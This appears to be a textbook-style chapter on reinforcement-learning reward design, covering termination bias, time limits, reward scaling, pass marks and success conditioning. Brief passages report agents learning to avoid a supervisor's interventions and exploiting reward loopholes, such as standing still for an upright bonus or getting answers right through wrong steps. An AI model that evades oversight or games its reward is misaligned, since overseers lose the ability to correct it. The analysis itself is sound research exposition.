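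Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show how strong this effect is in small gridworlds, using agents that learn from an expert's example. A classifier is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. As a control, they fixed the classifier's output so that the agent received the same reward at every step. With a constant reward of about +0.69, agents failed in every test episode of all five tasks. With a reward of about −0.69, they succeeded in every test episode of one task, an empty room where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early.

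The reward that produced that perfect score contained no information about the task. In another world, the agent had to open a red door, but opening any of four doors ended the episode, so the constant penalty taught it to open the nearest one. The paper reports a success rate of 25% in its text, as expected by chance, but 38% in its results table. In a third world, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed, and the agent never succeeded. A designer who tested only in the empty room would have thought the reward worked.

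Rewards that vary from step to step can have the same fault. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an expert reaches a goal in two steps. The classifier would give a reward of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the second and almost nothing for stepping back. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal gives a total discounted reward of 0.77, but stepping back once and repeating the first step gives 1.06. The paper's remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending no longer has a value of zero by default. Jena and colleagues found that this did not distinguish good endings from bad ones. With this remedy, the agent succeeded in only 26% of episodes in the four-door world, compared with 97% when the reward could be either positive or negative.

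The simplest precaution for a designer who writes the reward rule by hand is to give each way of ending an episode its own reward and compare that reward with the value of continuing. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small test environments, includes a quick way to check the learning algorithm for bias. In a world with three states, the agent can end the episode or keep moving between two states until time runs out. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending episodes does well in the second version and badly in the first.

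An episode's end can act as a penalty even when the designer adds none. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an agent that already had a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft continued training under a supervisor who stopped bad attempts. In one test, the added reward was always zero, so the agent should have kept its policy. But the algorithm treated each stop as a true end with no future value. The agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

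Stopping an episode also deprives the agent of experience. The same paper tested its main method with a supervisor who made mistakes. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, the agent still landed successfully 95% of the time. When needless stops would have interrupted 99% of full-length episodes, success fell to 61%, because the agent rarely experienced the later part of an episode.

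### Time limits

Designers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, and the learning algorithm has to treat that stop differently depending on whether it ends the task. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state, as when the agent reaches a goal or crashes, and no further reward is possible. Truncation means that time ran out before the task was over. If a race terminates after a certain number of laps, the agent should race to win over exactly that distance, but if the race is truncated there, the agent should drive as though it would go on.

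Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the choice can change the learned policy while every reward stays the same. Their gridworld has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and episodes stop after three steps. They trained three Q-learning agents:

- An agent with a separate table for each number of remaining steps learned to walk to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise to stay put. This is optimal if the limit is part of the task.
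- An agent that treated the limit as truncation, and so added the estimated value of the next state even on the last step, learned to head for the goal worth 50 from everywhere. This is optimal if the limit exists only during training.
- An ordinary agent, which treated the limit as a true end but could not see the time, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.

The ordinary agent's policy is wrong under either interpretation. Its table has one entry for each cell, whether three steps remain or one, so it averages over situations that differ greatly in value. Pardo and colleagues derive that the agent learns a value of 49 for the cell next to the larger goal, and that each further cell is worth roughly two-thirds of the one before. By their formula, a cell four steps away would be worth about 12, although no episode is long enough to reach the goal from there.

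Some tasks can be solved only if the agent knows the time. In another of their examples, the agent can wait and get no reward, or jump into a trap and get +1, followed by −1 at every later step. In an episode of ten steps, the best policy is to wait nine times and then jump. If the agent cannot see the time, its best policy is to always wait.

Networks show the same effects. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward in episodes of 300 steps. When the network's input included the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have caused a fall had the episode continued. Without that input and without discounting, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. When they treated the time limit as truncation, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping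 for at least a million steps. A similar correction raised the total reward of a simulated walking robot by about 10 to 20% in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The opposite mistake is to omit the signal that an episode has really ended. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this in Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a ball. A policy gradient agent with a learned baseline scored 0.996. When the researchers removed the end-of-episode signal but still reset the game, the score fell to 0.0007. Adding an artificial signal every 29 steps raised it to 0.992. The comparison covers one configuration of one algorithm, but the rewards and the game were identical in all three conditions.

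Episode length also determines whether discounting changes which policy is best when the reward comes only at the end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that it does not in episodes of fixed length, because every success shrinks by the same factor. If success ends the episode early, discounting favours quick successes over likely ones. Suppose one policy succeeds at step 5 60% of the time and another succeeds at step 20 70% of the time. At γ = 0.95 their returns are 0.49 and 0.26, so the less reliable policy has the higher return. A designer who cares only about the probability of success can set γ to 1.

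### Scaling and shifting the rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy, because it multiplies every return by that number. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, since every return then changes by the same amount. If the agent can influence when an episode ends, a positive constant acts as a bonus for surviving and a negative one as a penalty for each step. In Jueng's grid, adding more than about 0.63 to every reward, including those for the goal and the pits, makes it best never to finish. Subtracting more than about 5.04 makes it best to fall into a pit.

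A change to the rewards can affect learning even if it leaves the optimal policy the same. Scaling all rewards doesn't change which action ranks highest in a Q-learning table that starts at zero, because all the entries scale in proportion. It does affect REINFORCE, because the return multiplies the size of each update. In the earlier example of a choice between left and right, a return of 10 raised the probability of going right from 50% to 73%. If all rewards were ten times larger, the same episode would raise it to more than 99.99%, and the agent would almost stop exploring. With rewards ten times smaller, the probability would rise only to 52.5%.

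Adding a constant can be just as harmful. Suppose going left earns 0 and going right earns 10, and the designer adds 100 to both. Right is still better by 10, but the agent becomes almost certain to repeat whichever action it tries first. Adding the constant does the opposite of subtracting a baseline, so subtracting a good baseline would remove the problem.

Q-learning with a network is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. The network's first estimates are arbitrary, and very small rewards may take a long time to outweigh them. Very large rewards cause large changes to the weights, which all states share.

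Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, added extra rewards or penalties at randomly chosen steps while training a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target. The usual reward was −1 at each step until the object reached the target and 0 after that. An extra −1 helped more the more often they applied it. An extra −5 before success worked best of all when they applied it about half the time, but helped less when they applied it more often. An extra +1 made learning worse, and the robot practically stopped learning when they applied it at more than half of all steps.

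These results do not show that negative rewards are better in general. The training method also relabelled failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever the object had ended up. About 80% of the training data was these relabelled steps, which always had a reward of 0. Adding 1 to the other rewards changed failure from −1 to 0, the same value as a relabelled success, which removed the difference the robot was learning from. Vargas and colleagues expect that raising the relabelled reward to +1 as well would have improved learning. They also trained every version from the same random seed, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

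### Choosing sizes for faster learning

If many reward rules share an optimal policy, a designer can choose the one easiest to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for a grid like Gao's. Only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal. Q-learning agents trained on those 5,000 differed widely in how soon they preferred the right actions.

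Sowerby and colleagues looked for two properties that might explain the differences. The first is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A larger gap is easier to detect from rough estimates. The second is the horizon, how far ahead an agent must look for the intended policy to be best. They measured it by how far the discount factor could fall before the optimal policy changed. They used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find rewards with a large gap and a short horizon.

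For the grid, the method changed the step reward from −0.04 to −0.0223 and the goal reward from +1 to +0.6119, and left the bad exit at −1. Relative to the goal reward, the penalty for the bad exit became about 1.6 times as large and the penalty for a step slightly smaller. Over 100,000 steps, agents preferred the right action 88,364 times on average, compared with 83,666 under the original rewards. The improvement is modest, and the method needs a full model of the world and the intended policy in advance. It is more useful for studying what makes a reward easy to learn from than for solving a new task.

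The clearest example from Sowerby and colleagues is a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end. One rule gives +1 at the goal and zero elsewhere, and another gives −1 per step and zero at the goal. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed in 1993 that when the learner's table starts at zero, the time to learn such tasks can grow exponentially with the number of states under the first rule. Under the second, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Sowerby and colleagues confirmed on the chain that the step penalty leads to faster learning.

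Under the goal reward, a state n steps from the goal is worth γⁿ. Under the step penalty, it is worth −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.95 equals 20γⁿ − 20. The step penalty therefore multiplies every value by 20 and then subtracts 20. The multiplication makes no difference to a table that starts at zero, even though it widens the smallest action gap from 0.0024 to 0.0485. The advantage comes from the subtraction, which makes the starting value of zero higher than the true value of any state short of the goal. Each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so the agent keeps trying new ones. Under the goal reward, every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. A designer could get much the same benefit from the goal reward by starting the table at about 1.

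### Tasks that no reward sizes can express

Sometimes no choice of reward values will work. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only Markov rewards, which cannot depend on anything before the current step. It describes a task as a set of acceptable policies and proves that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes all of those policies optimal and no others. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction around a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

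A smaller case shows why. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and presses a red or a blue button in each. The buttons do not affect where it goes next, and the task is to press different colours in the two rooms. Its return is the sum of a part from the first room and a part from the second, so

return(red, blue) + return(blue, red) = return(red, red) + return(blue, blue)

Both sides contain the same four parts, so their sums are equal. If the two policies on the left are optimal, the two on the right must be too. Requiring only that both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones would not help, because the two sums would then differ.

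A designer can often avoid the problem. If one acceptable policy is enough, the designer can reward red in the first room and blue in the second. To leave the choice open, the designer can add the last button pressed to the state and give a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour. The hard part is noticing that the state lacks this information, because an agent may still earn the maximum return when the reward rule cannot express the task.

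Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in worlds with about four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An agent that maximises expected return ignores risk, for example, so it is indifferent between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, even if the designer prefers one of them.

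Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment the designer can fully describe, either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It works only if the rewards can take any value. If the designer restricts them to a fixed list, such as −1, 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm for it is known. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

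## Setting how many correct decisions earn a reward

A designer can let an agent finish a series of decisions and then give it a single reward if the number of correct decisions reaches a pass mark. An untrained agent almost never reaches a strict pass mark, while a lax one lets the agent earn the reward despite mistakes. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RL Perceptron*, built a model simple enough for them to calculate both effects.

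### A student, a teacher and a pass mark

The agent in Patel and colleagues' model is a perceptron called the student. An episode consists of T yes-or-no decisions. For each decision, the student receives a list x of D random numbers and answers yes if their weighted sum is positive. A second perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, defines the correct answers. The student never receives those answers, only one signal at the end of the episode indicating whether it reached the pass mark.

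After an episode that passes, the student's weights w change as follows:

w ← w + (η / T√D) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_T x_T)

Here y is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and η is the step size multiplied by the reward. Adding yx to the weights makes the student more likely to give the same answer to a similar input. After a failed episode the weights don't change, unless the designer adds a penalty.

This is a simplified form of REINFORCE, which also strengthens every decision in a successful episode, right or wrong. Patel and colleagues also ran the exact REINFORCE update, and the learning curves had the same shapes and order.

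### Reducing the student to two numbers

The simulated students had 900 weights, but a student's accuracy depends on only one number, the overlap ρ. This is the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's, when each set of weights is treated as an arrow in D dimensions. The probability of a wrong decision is

error = arccos(ρ)/π

Each perceptron divides the possible inputs into a yes side and a no side. The student and teacher give different answers only for inputs that fall between their dividing lines. The share of such inputs is the student's error, and it equals the angle between the two arrows divided by 180°. An untrained student's arrow is at about 90° to the teacher's, so ρ is about 0 and the error is about 50%. At 60°, ρ is 0.5 and the error is 33%. At 18°, ρ is 0.95 and the error is 10%.

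To follow ρ through training, Patel and colleagues track two quantities. R measures how far the student's weights point in the teacher's direction, and Q is the squared length of the student's weights, both scaled so that ρ = R/√Q. When D is very large, the randomness of single episodes averages out and both quantities change smoothly. If only a perfect episode earns reward, they obey

dR/dα = η(1 + ρ)P^(T−1) / √(2π)

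dQ/dα = 2η√Q(1 + ρ)P^(T−1) / √(2π) + η²P^T / T

where P is the probability that a single decision is correct and α is training time, the number of episodes divided by D.

The factor P^(T−1) is the probability that all the other decisions in the episode are correct. If any of them is wrong, a correct decision earns nothing. The first equation describes the student's progress in the teacher's direction. In the second equation, the first term is growth along the student's current direction, and the last term is noise, because every update also adds the irrelevant parts of the inputs to the weights. In simulations with 900 weights, the students followed the predicted curves closely.

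When P is near one half, P^(T−1) is tiny, so the student barely improves for a long time and then improves rapidly. This plateau gets longer as T increases. A perceptron that receives the correct answer after every decision has no such plateau.

### The first episodes under different pass marks

Suppose an episode has 13 decisions and an untrained student gets each one right half the time. On average, it gets all 13 right in one of every 8,192 (2¹³) episodes, at least 10 right in 4.6% of episodes, and at least 7 right in exactly half.

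Passing more often speeds up learning only if the passing episodes contain more right decisions than wrong ones. At this stage, each right decision that the update strengthens moves the student towards the teacher, and each wrong one moves it away by the same amount on average. The speed of early learning is therefore proportional to the surplus of right decisions over wrong ones in all passing episodes together:

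| Pass mark | Passing episodes in 8,192 | Surplus of right decisions | Early speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 10 | 378 | 2,860 | 220 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 12,012 | 924 |
| 1 | 8,191 | 13 | 1 |

With a pass mark of 7, about 39% of the decisions the update strengthens are wrong, but so many episodes pass that learning starts 924 times as fast as with a mark of 13. With a mark of 1, the student fails only if it gets every decision wrong, so nearly every update is noise, and average progress is no faster than when the student must get every decision right.

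A follow-up by Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, derives the general formula. For a pass mark of n, the early speed relative to the strictest mark is the number of ways to choose n − 1 items from T − 1.

### Why a lax pass mark leaves mistakes in place

The ranking reverses as the student improves. If the student is right 90% of the time and the pass mark is 10, a right decision earns reward in 97.4% of episodes, because the episode passes when at least nine of the other twelve decisions are right. A wrong decision earns reward in 88.9% of episodes, because at least ten of the other twelve must then be right. The student learns only from the difference of 8.5 percentage points, which is the probability that exactly nine of the others are right and this decision determines whether the episode passes.

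The equations for R and Q under a general pass mark n combine into one that shows this directly:

dρ/dα = η(1 − ρ²)K / √(2πQ) − η²ρS / (2TQ)

K is the probability that a decision settles the result, and S is the probability that the episode passes. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher. The second is the noise, which every passing episode adds. (The published equation for Q under a general pass mark has a minus sign where there should be a plus. Strengthening any decision, right or wrong, lengthens the student's weights on average.)

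For T = 13, K changes with the student's accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy | Pass mark 13 | Pass mark 10 | Pass mark 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 5.4% | 22.6% |
| 80% | 6.9% | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 28.2% | 8.5% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.02% | below one in a billion |

A student that is right 99% of the time fails a pass mark of 10 correct decisions about once in 150,000 episodes. But it makes at least one mistake in 12% of episodes, and the update strengthens nearly all of those mistakes. The update would strengthen none of them if the pass mark were 13.

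Copying the teacher perfectly is the optimal policy under all three pass marks, since a perfect student always passes and any other student sometimes fails. But with a low pass mark, the last few percentage points of accuracy hardly change the return, so the student gets almost no signal to improve further.

In simulations with T = 13, Patel and colleagues found that lower pass marks gave faster early learning but worse accuracy later on, as expected. The 2026 follow-up shows that how long the remaining error lasts depends on whether the weights can grow. If they can, successive updates turn the student less and less, so the noise fades and the error keeps falling under any pass mark above half of T, though at very different rates. Over training time t, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to √(log t / t) under the strictest mark and to (log t)^(−1/(T−n)) under a laxer mark n. By these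 formulas, going from a thousand units of training time to a million cuts the error by a factor of 22 with a mark of 13, by about 21% with a mark of 10 and by 11% with a mark of 7.

If the weights have a fixed length, the noise never fades and the error stops falling at a floor. Dividing the step size by 100 lowers that floor tenfold when a reward requires 13 correct decisions, but only 2.5-fold when it requires 10 and 1.8-fold when it requires 7.

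*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a similar problem in language models, where an unreliable checker sometimes rewards wrong answers. The outcome depends on the probability that a right answer earns reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. If the difference is positive, errors in checking mainly slow learning down, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. For a single decision in the perceptron, this difference is K, which is never negative, so a lax pass mark does not make the student unlearn the task. But K shrinks towards zero as the student improves, and at some point the noise cancels out what remains.

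### Raising the difficulty during training

Since lax marks work best early and strict ones late, it makes sense to raise the pass mark during training, and the formula for K gives a schedule. For T = 13, the mark with the highest K is 7 at an accuracy of 50%, 11 at 80%, 12 at 90%, and 13 from about 92% upwards. This schedule leaves out the noise term, which favours stricter marks because fewer episodes pass. A designer who can't measure accuracy could watch the pass rate instead. At the first three of those settings, the student passes between 50% and 62% of episodes, so a student that passes much more often is probably ready for a higher mark.

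Patel and colleagues calculated a different schedule, in which every decision must be correct but episodes start short and get longer. For a student whose weights have a fixed length, they chose the episode length that gives the largest immediate gain in ρ per episode. With η = 1, their formula gives 4 decisions at an accuracy of 80%, 17 at 90% and 62 at 95%. Short episodes are easier to pass, but longer ones average the noise over more decisions, which matters more once the student is accurate. In their simulations, this schedule did better than every constant episode length they tested.

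The schedule has limits as practical advice. It counts episodes, not decisions, so an episode of 62 decisions counts the same as an episode of 4. When the weights could grow freely, the best episode length rose much more slowly and showed no clear trend. The best step size also changes during training, and for fixed-length weights it should shrink as the student improves.

In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied increasing difficulty in another exactly solvable model. Their agent chooses one number per episode, and its reward is a narrow bump around a target number. The target's effective width combines the width of the bump with the agent's random exploration. If the agent starts far from the target, its learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance, measured in effective widths.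 In the simplest version, an agent that starts six widths away takes nearly 9,000 times as long as one that starts four widths away. Shrinking the effective width as the agent got closer worked better than shrinking it at a steady rate.

Vastola and colleagues' model can also fail in a way that the perceptron can't. If the agent is penalized for effort, it can learn to do nothing, and a narrow target makes this more likely because the reward is too far away to influence the agent. Starting with a wide target draws the agent away from zero, but when they narrowed it too early, the agent stayed near zero. Gradually increasing the difficulty made little difference when the reward gave useful feedback at any distance.

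### Penalties for failure

A penalty for failing lets the student learn something from every episode. Patel and colleagues found that a small penalty shortens the plateau, but a larger one can trap the student at low accuracy.

The untrained student with 13 decisions and a pass mark of 13 has 8,192 possible patterns of right and wrong decisions. Across all these patterns, right and wrong decisions are equally common. The one perfect episode has 13 more right decisions than wrong, so the 8,191 failures together have only 13 more wrong decisions than right. If the penalty is as large as the reward, penalising all those failures doubles the average pull towards the teacher, but it adds 8,191 updates that consist almost entirely of noise.

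If the weights can change length, the penalty also shortens them by weakening the student's own decisions, so later updates change their direction more. This helps the student leave the plateau sooner, but it also makes the noise more disruptive.

With fixed-length weights, a large enough penalty creates a second resting point, an accuracy at which the pull towards the teacher and the noise cancel out. For T = 13 and η = 1, solving the published equation gives these results:

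- With a penalty below about 0.25 times the reward, the student ends up at an accuracy of roughly 91%.
- From about 0.25 to a little over 0.7, that resting point still exists, but there is another at an accuracy of 55% or less. A student that starts with random weights almost always stops there.
- With a still larger penalty, only the poor resting point remains.

Patel and colleagues found that this middle range shrinks for shorter episodes and vanishes if they are short enough, leaving one resting point, which may still be a poor one. When the weights are free to grow, the limits can be much tighter. For T = 8 and a reward of 1, students with no penalty could learn the task perfectly from any starting weights. With a penalty of 0.045, the result depended on the starting weights, and with 0.05, every student ended at the poor resting point. In simulations, chance sometimes moved a student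 from the poor resting point to the good one, so results varied a lot between runs.

A penalty just below the threshold also slows training. The student still reaches the good resting point, but it first spends a long time near where a slightly larger penalty would create the poor one, because the pull and the noise nearly cancel there. Training time rises steeply as the penalty approaches the threshold. Only a narrow range of small penalties made training faster overall.

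A reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of 0.25 for failing is the same as a reward of 1.25 for passing with a fixed baseline of 0.25. This baseline is far too high for a student that passes once in 8,192 episodes. A learned baseline would stay near zero until the student passed more often, so it is probably better than a fixed penalty for learning from failures.

### Part-way and per-decision rewards

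Patel and colleagues also modelled two ways of giving some reward before the student can pass. In the first, the student gets a small extra reward if all its decisions up to some point in the episode are correct. Suppose the full reward is 1, and getting the first six of 13 decisions right earns 0.2. An untrained student earns the smaller reward once in 64 episodes, and at first it learns about 13 times as fast as it would with the full reward alone. The update credits this reward only to the first six decisions, which were all correct, so unlike a lax pass mark, it doesn't strengthen any mistakes.

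In the second scheme, each correct decision earns a small reward. Even 0.01 per decision makes early learning 42 times as fast, because a decision's reward no longer depends on the other twelve. But in the model, as in REINFORCE, each decision also gets credit for any reward that comes later in the episode. An early wrong decision therefore gets credit from the correct ones that follow, which adds noise.

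The equations matched the simulations for both schemes. Patel and colleagues warn that several methods of speeding up early learning gave worse performance in the long run. None of these rewards changes the optimal policy in the perceptron, because copying the teacher earns the maximum reward under each of them. In other tasks, intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless the designer gives them a special form.

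### Tests in two video games

To test whether the trade-off appears outside the model, Patel and colleagues trained agents on a modified version of the video game Bossfight. The agent moves left or right to dodge projectiles and earns a reward only if it survives for 100 steps. It can't defeat its enemy, and asteroids at the edges stop it from hiding in the corners. The number of lives sets the pass mark, since an agent with four lives can take three hits and still earn the reward. The network had a single layer, as in the theory, and received the screen as 6,720 numbers. Patel and colleagues used the exact REINFORCE update and trained ten agents in each condition.

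Agents with four lives learned faster at first, but agents with one life eventually overtook them. In both groups, the networks' weights kept the agent below the enemy, where projectiles arrive straight down and are easier to dodge. The weights of the one-life agents placed more emphasis on dodging the projectiles.

Both groups took their tests with one life, the condition the stricter group had trained in. This is a fair test if the intended task is to avoid every hit, but it doesn't show that the one-life agents would also do better with four lives. The two rules may not have the same optimal policy in this game, because an agent with lives to spare can afford to take a hit to reach a safer position. Some of the difference could therefore come from what the rules reward rather than from how the agents learned.

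The second game was Pong, with a deeper network and 20 agents per condition. An agent earned reward only if it kept returning the ball for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps, depending on the condition. Longer times slowed learning at first, but later in training the 70-step agents were improving faster than the 50-step agents, which were improving faster than the 30-step agents. The 90-step agents never caught up. Patel and colleagues think they needed more training, because they were still not earning rewards regularly when the experiment ended.

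*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same work, reports significance tests for Pong. The 30-step agents differed clearly from the 50-step agents (p = 0.00096) and the 70-step agents (p = 0.00002). The difference between the 50-step and 70-step agents could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Longer episodes also let an agent practise situations that arise only late in a game, which might explain some of the advantage. Pong is weaker evidence for the trade-off than Bossfight because training stopped before any group had reached its final level of performance.

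### What the model leaves out

The perceptron model's most important simplification is that the student's decisions don't affect what it sees next. Each input is a fresh random draw, so a mistake at step 1 doesn't make step 2 harder. In a gridworld, one wrong move can put the agent in a pit or on a different route. Powers such as P¹³ are exact only because the model's decisions are independent. If one early mistake tends to cause several more, an agent may fail badly in some episodes and make no mistakes in others, and its pass rate could be much higher or lower than the formula predicts.

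The model also has no states to explore and no value estimates. There are only two answers, the inputs follow a bell curve, and a student with the right weights can copy the teacher perfectly. Reward always depends on how many decisions were truly correct, so the student cannot game it. A designer can use the model to see how a pass mark affects learning, but not to check whether the count it is based on measures the right thing.

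*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) drops the assumption of independence and models a language model's reasoning as a chain in which each step depends on the earlier ones. Only the final answer earns reward. The paper proves that if the correct steps have a large enough advantage over the alternatives, the model learns the right chain in a number of training rounds that grows with the square of the chain's length. This is far fewer rounds than the perceptron's plateau would suggest. But if the model starts out performing poorly, it can fail to learn even very simple chains. It can also keep earning reward for correct answers reached through wrong steps.

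The 2026 follow-up by Patel and colleagues keeps the independent decisions but trains the student on the teacher's answers, some of them deliberately wrong, before giving any reward. With 12 decisions that must all be correct, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% this way would raise the pass rate from one in 4,096 to about one in 15. The early training shortened or removed the plateau. Patel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. Versions first trained on worked examples improved sooner than the version without this preparation, whose reward stayed near zero at first. The experiment used only three random seeds and a model far more complex than a perceptron, so it supports the general pattern but not the formulas.

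## Turning a graded score into pass or fail

Many tasks produce a graded score, such as how far a robot walked or how close a gripper came to its target, instead of a count of correct decisions. A designer can still set a pass mark θ and give a reward of 1 when the score Y exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected reward is then the probability that Y exceeds θ, whatever the average of Y is. With a pass mark of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both earn 1, and a near miss earns 0, the same as a complete failure.

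Sometimes a pass mark matches the intended task. When parts have to fit their sockets, for example, a low average error is no use if most of them don't fit. A pass mark causes problems when the designer wants a high average score and uses the mark only for convenience.

### A steady option and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses between two options once per episode. The steady option always scores 0.6. The gamble scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.3. The agent starts by choosing each option half the time, so its average score is 0.45. The designer runs many episodes, discards those that fail, and trains the agent to repeat its choices from those that pass.

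With a pass mark of 0.5, 100 episodes yield about 50 passes from the steady option and 15 from the gamble. The agent learns to choose the steady option 77% of the time (50 of the 65 passes), and its average score rises to 0.53. With a pass mark of 0.8, only gambles pass, so the agent learns to gamble every time and its average score falls to 0.30.

An unbiased conversion avoids this by passing each episode with probability equal to its score Y, so a score of 0.6 passes 60% of the time. Every policy's probability of passing then equals its average score.

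| Rule for passing | Steady passes | Gamble passes | Steady's share after imitation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y above 0.5 | 100% | 30% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Y above 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Probability Y | 60% | 30% | 67% | 0.50 |

A low pass mark can also mislead the agent, by making it too cautious. If the gamble succeeded 70% of the time, it would have the higher average score, but the steady option would still pass a mark of 0.5 more often. Training the agent to imitate its passing attempts would then lower its average score from 0.65 to 0.64.

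When the pass mark applies to the total over several choices, the best choice depends on the score so far. Suppose the agent chooses three times between the original two options and passes if its total exceeds 1.9. Its best policy is to gamble first. If it wins, it takes the steady option twice, which guarantees a pass. If it loses, it gambles twice more. This policy passes 36% of the time, with an average total of 1.08. Always choosing the steady option gives a higher average total, 1.8, but never passes. An agent that can't see its running total can't follow the best policy and passes at most 30% of the time.

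### What imitating success achieves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this kind of training success conditioning. Developers of language models use a version of it when they train a model on its own best answers. If π₀ is the starting policy, the new policy is

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the probability of passing after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of that probability over the actions π₀ takes there. An action that leads to a pass twice as often as average becomes twice as likely.

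Russo shows that if the designer collects fresh episodes after every small step of imitation, the average update points in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for passing. A small agent that learns by REINFORCE with a pass mark of 0.8 would therefore also drift towards the gamble.

How much one round of imitation helps depends on what Russo calls action-influence. A state's action-influence is the variance of the pass probabilities of the actions the policy chooses there, divided by the square of their mean. Under the unbiased conversion, the steady option and the gamble have pass probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the action-influence is 0.15²/0.45², or 1/9. One round of imitation raises the average score from 0.45 to 0.50, also an improvement of one ninth.

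Russo proves that this equality always holds for a single decision. In longer episodes, the relative improvement in the pass rate from each state is at least as large as the action-influence there. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the pass rate, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, one option succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. If the policy initially chooses each option equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible gain. The change in the policy, on a suitable measure, also equals the action-influence, so a designer can spot this failure by comparing the old and new policies, without running more episodes.

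Repeating the procedure helps, though Russo left open whether it always reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does, under mild conditions, if the starting policy sometimes takes the actions the best policy needs. For a single decision, each round multiplies the odds of choosing one option over another by the ratio of their pass rates. In Russo's example that ratio is about 1.02, so the agent needs 110 rounds to choose the better option 90% of the time.

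The guarantee applies to whatever score the designer conditions on. With a pass mark of 0.8, the procedure converges on the gamble, because the gamble passes more often. The first round reduces the probability of the steady option to exactly zero, and no later round can raise it. Lowering the mark afterwards would not help unless the designer also made the agent try the steady option again.

### When a pass mark helps and when it harms

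A mark of 0.5 gave a larger improvement than the unbiased conversion, 0.08 against 0.05. Russo derives a formula that explains why:

gain with the mark / gain with the unbiased conversion = √(action-influence with the mark / action-influence with the unbiased conversion) × correlation

Both gains are increases in the true score from changing the choice in one state. The square root measures how sharply the mark distinguishes between actions, and the correlation measures how well the actions' pass rates match their average scores.

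At a mark of 0.5, the pass rates are 1 and 0.3, and the average scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The pass rates differ more relative to their mean, so the square root is 1.62. The correlation is 1, so the average score rises by 0.05 × 1.62 = 0.08. At a mark of 0.8, the pass rates are 0 and 0.3, and the square root rises to 3. But the higher average score now goes with the lower pass rate, so the correlation is −1 and the larger square root increases the loss. The average score falls by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

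Russo's larger example has 100 options, or "arms". One arm's scores stay close to their average of 0.9. The other 99 arms average 0.5, but most of their scores are near 0 or 1. The starting policy chooses all arms equally often. Russo finds that moderate-to-high pass marks do better than the unbiased conversion, while extreme pass marks lower the average score.

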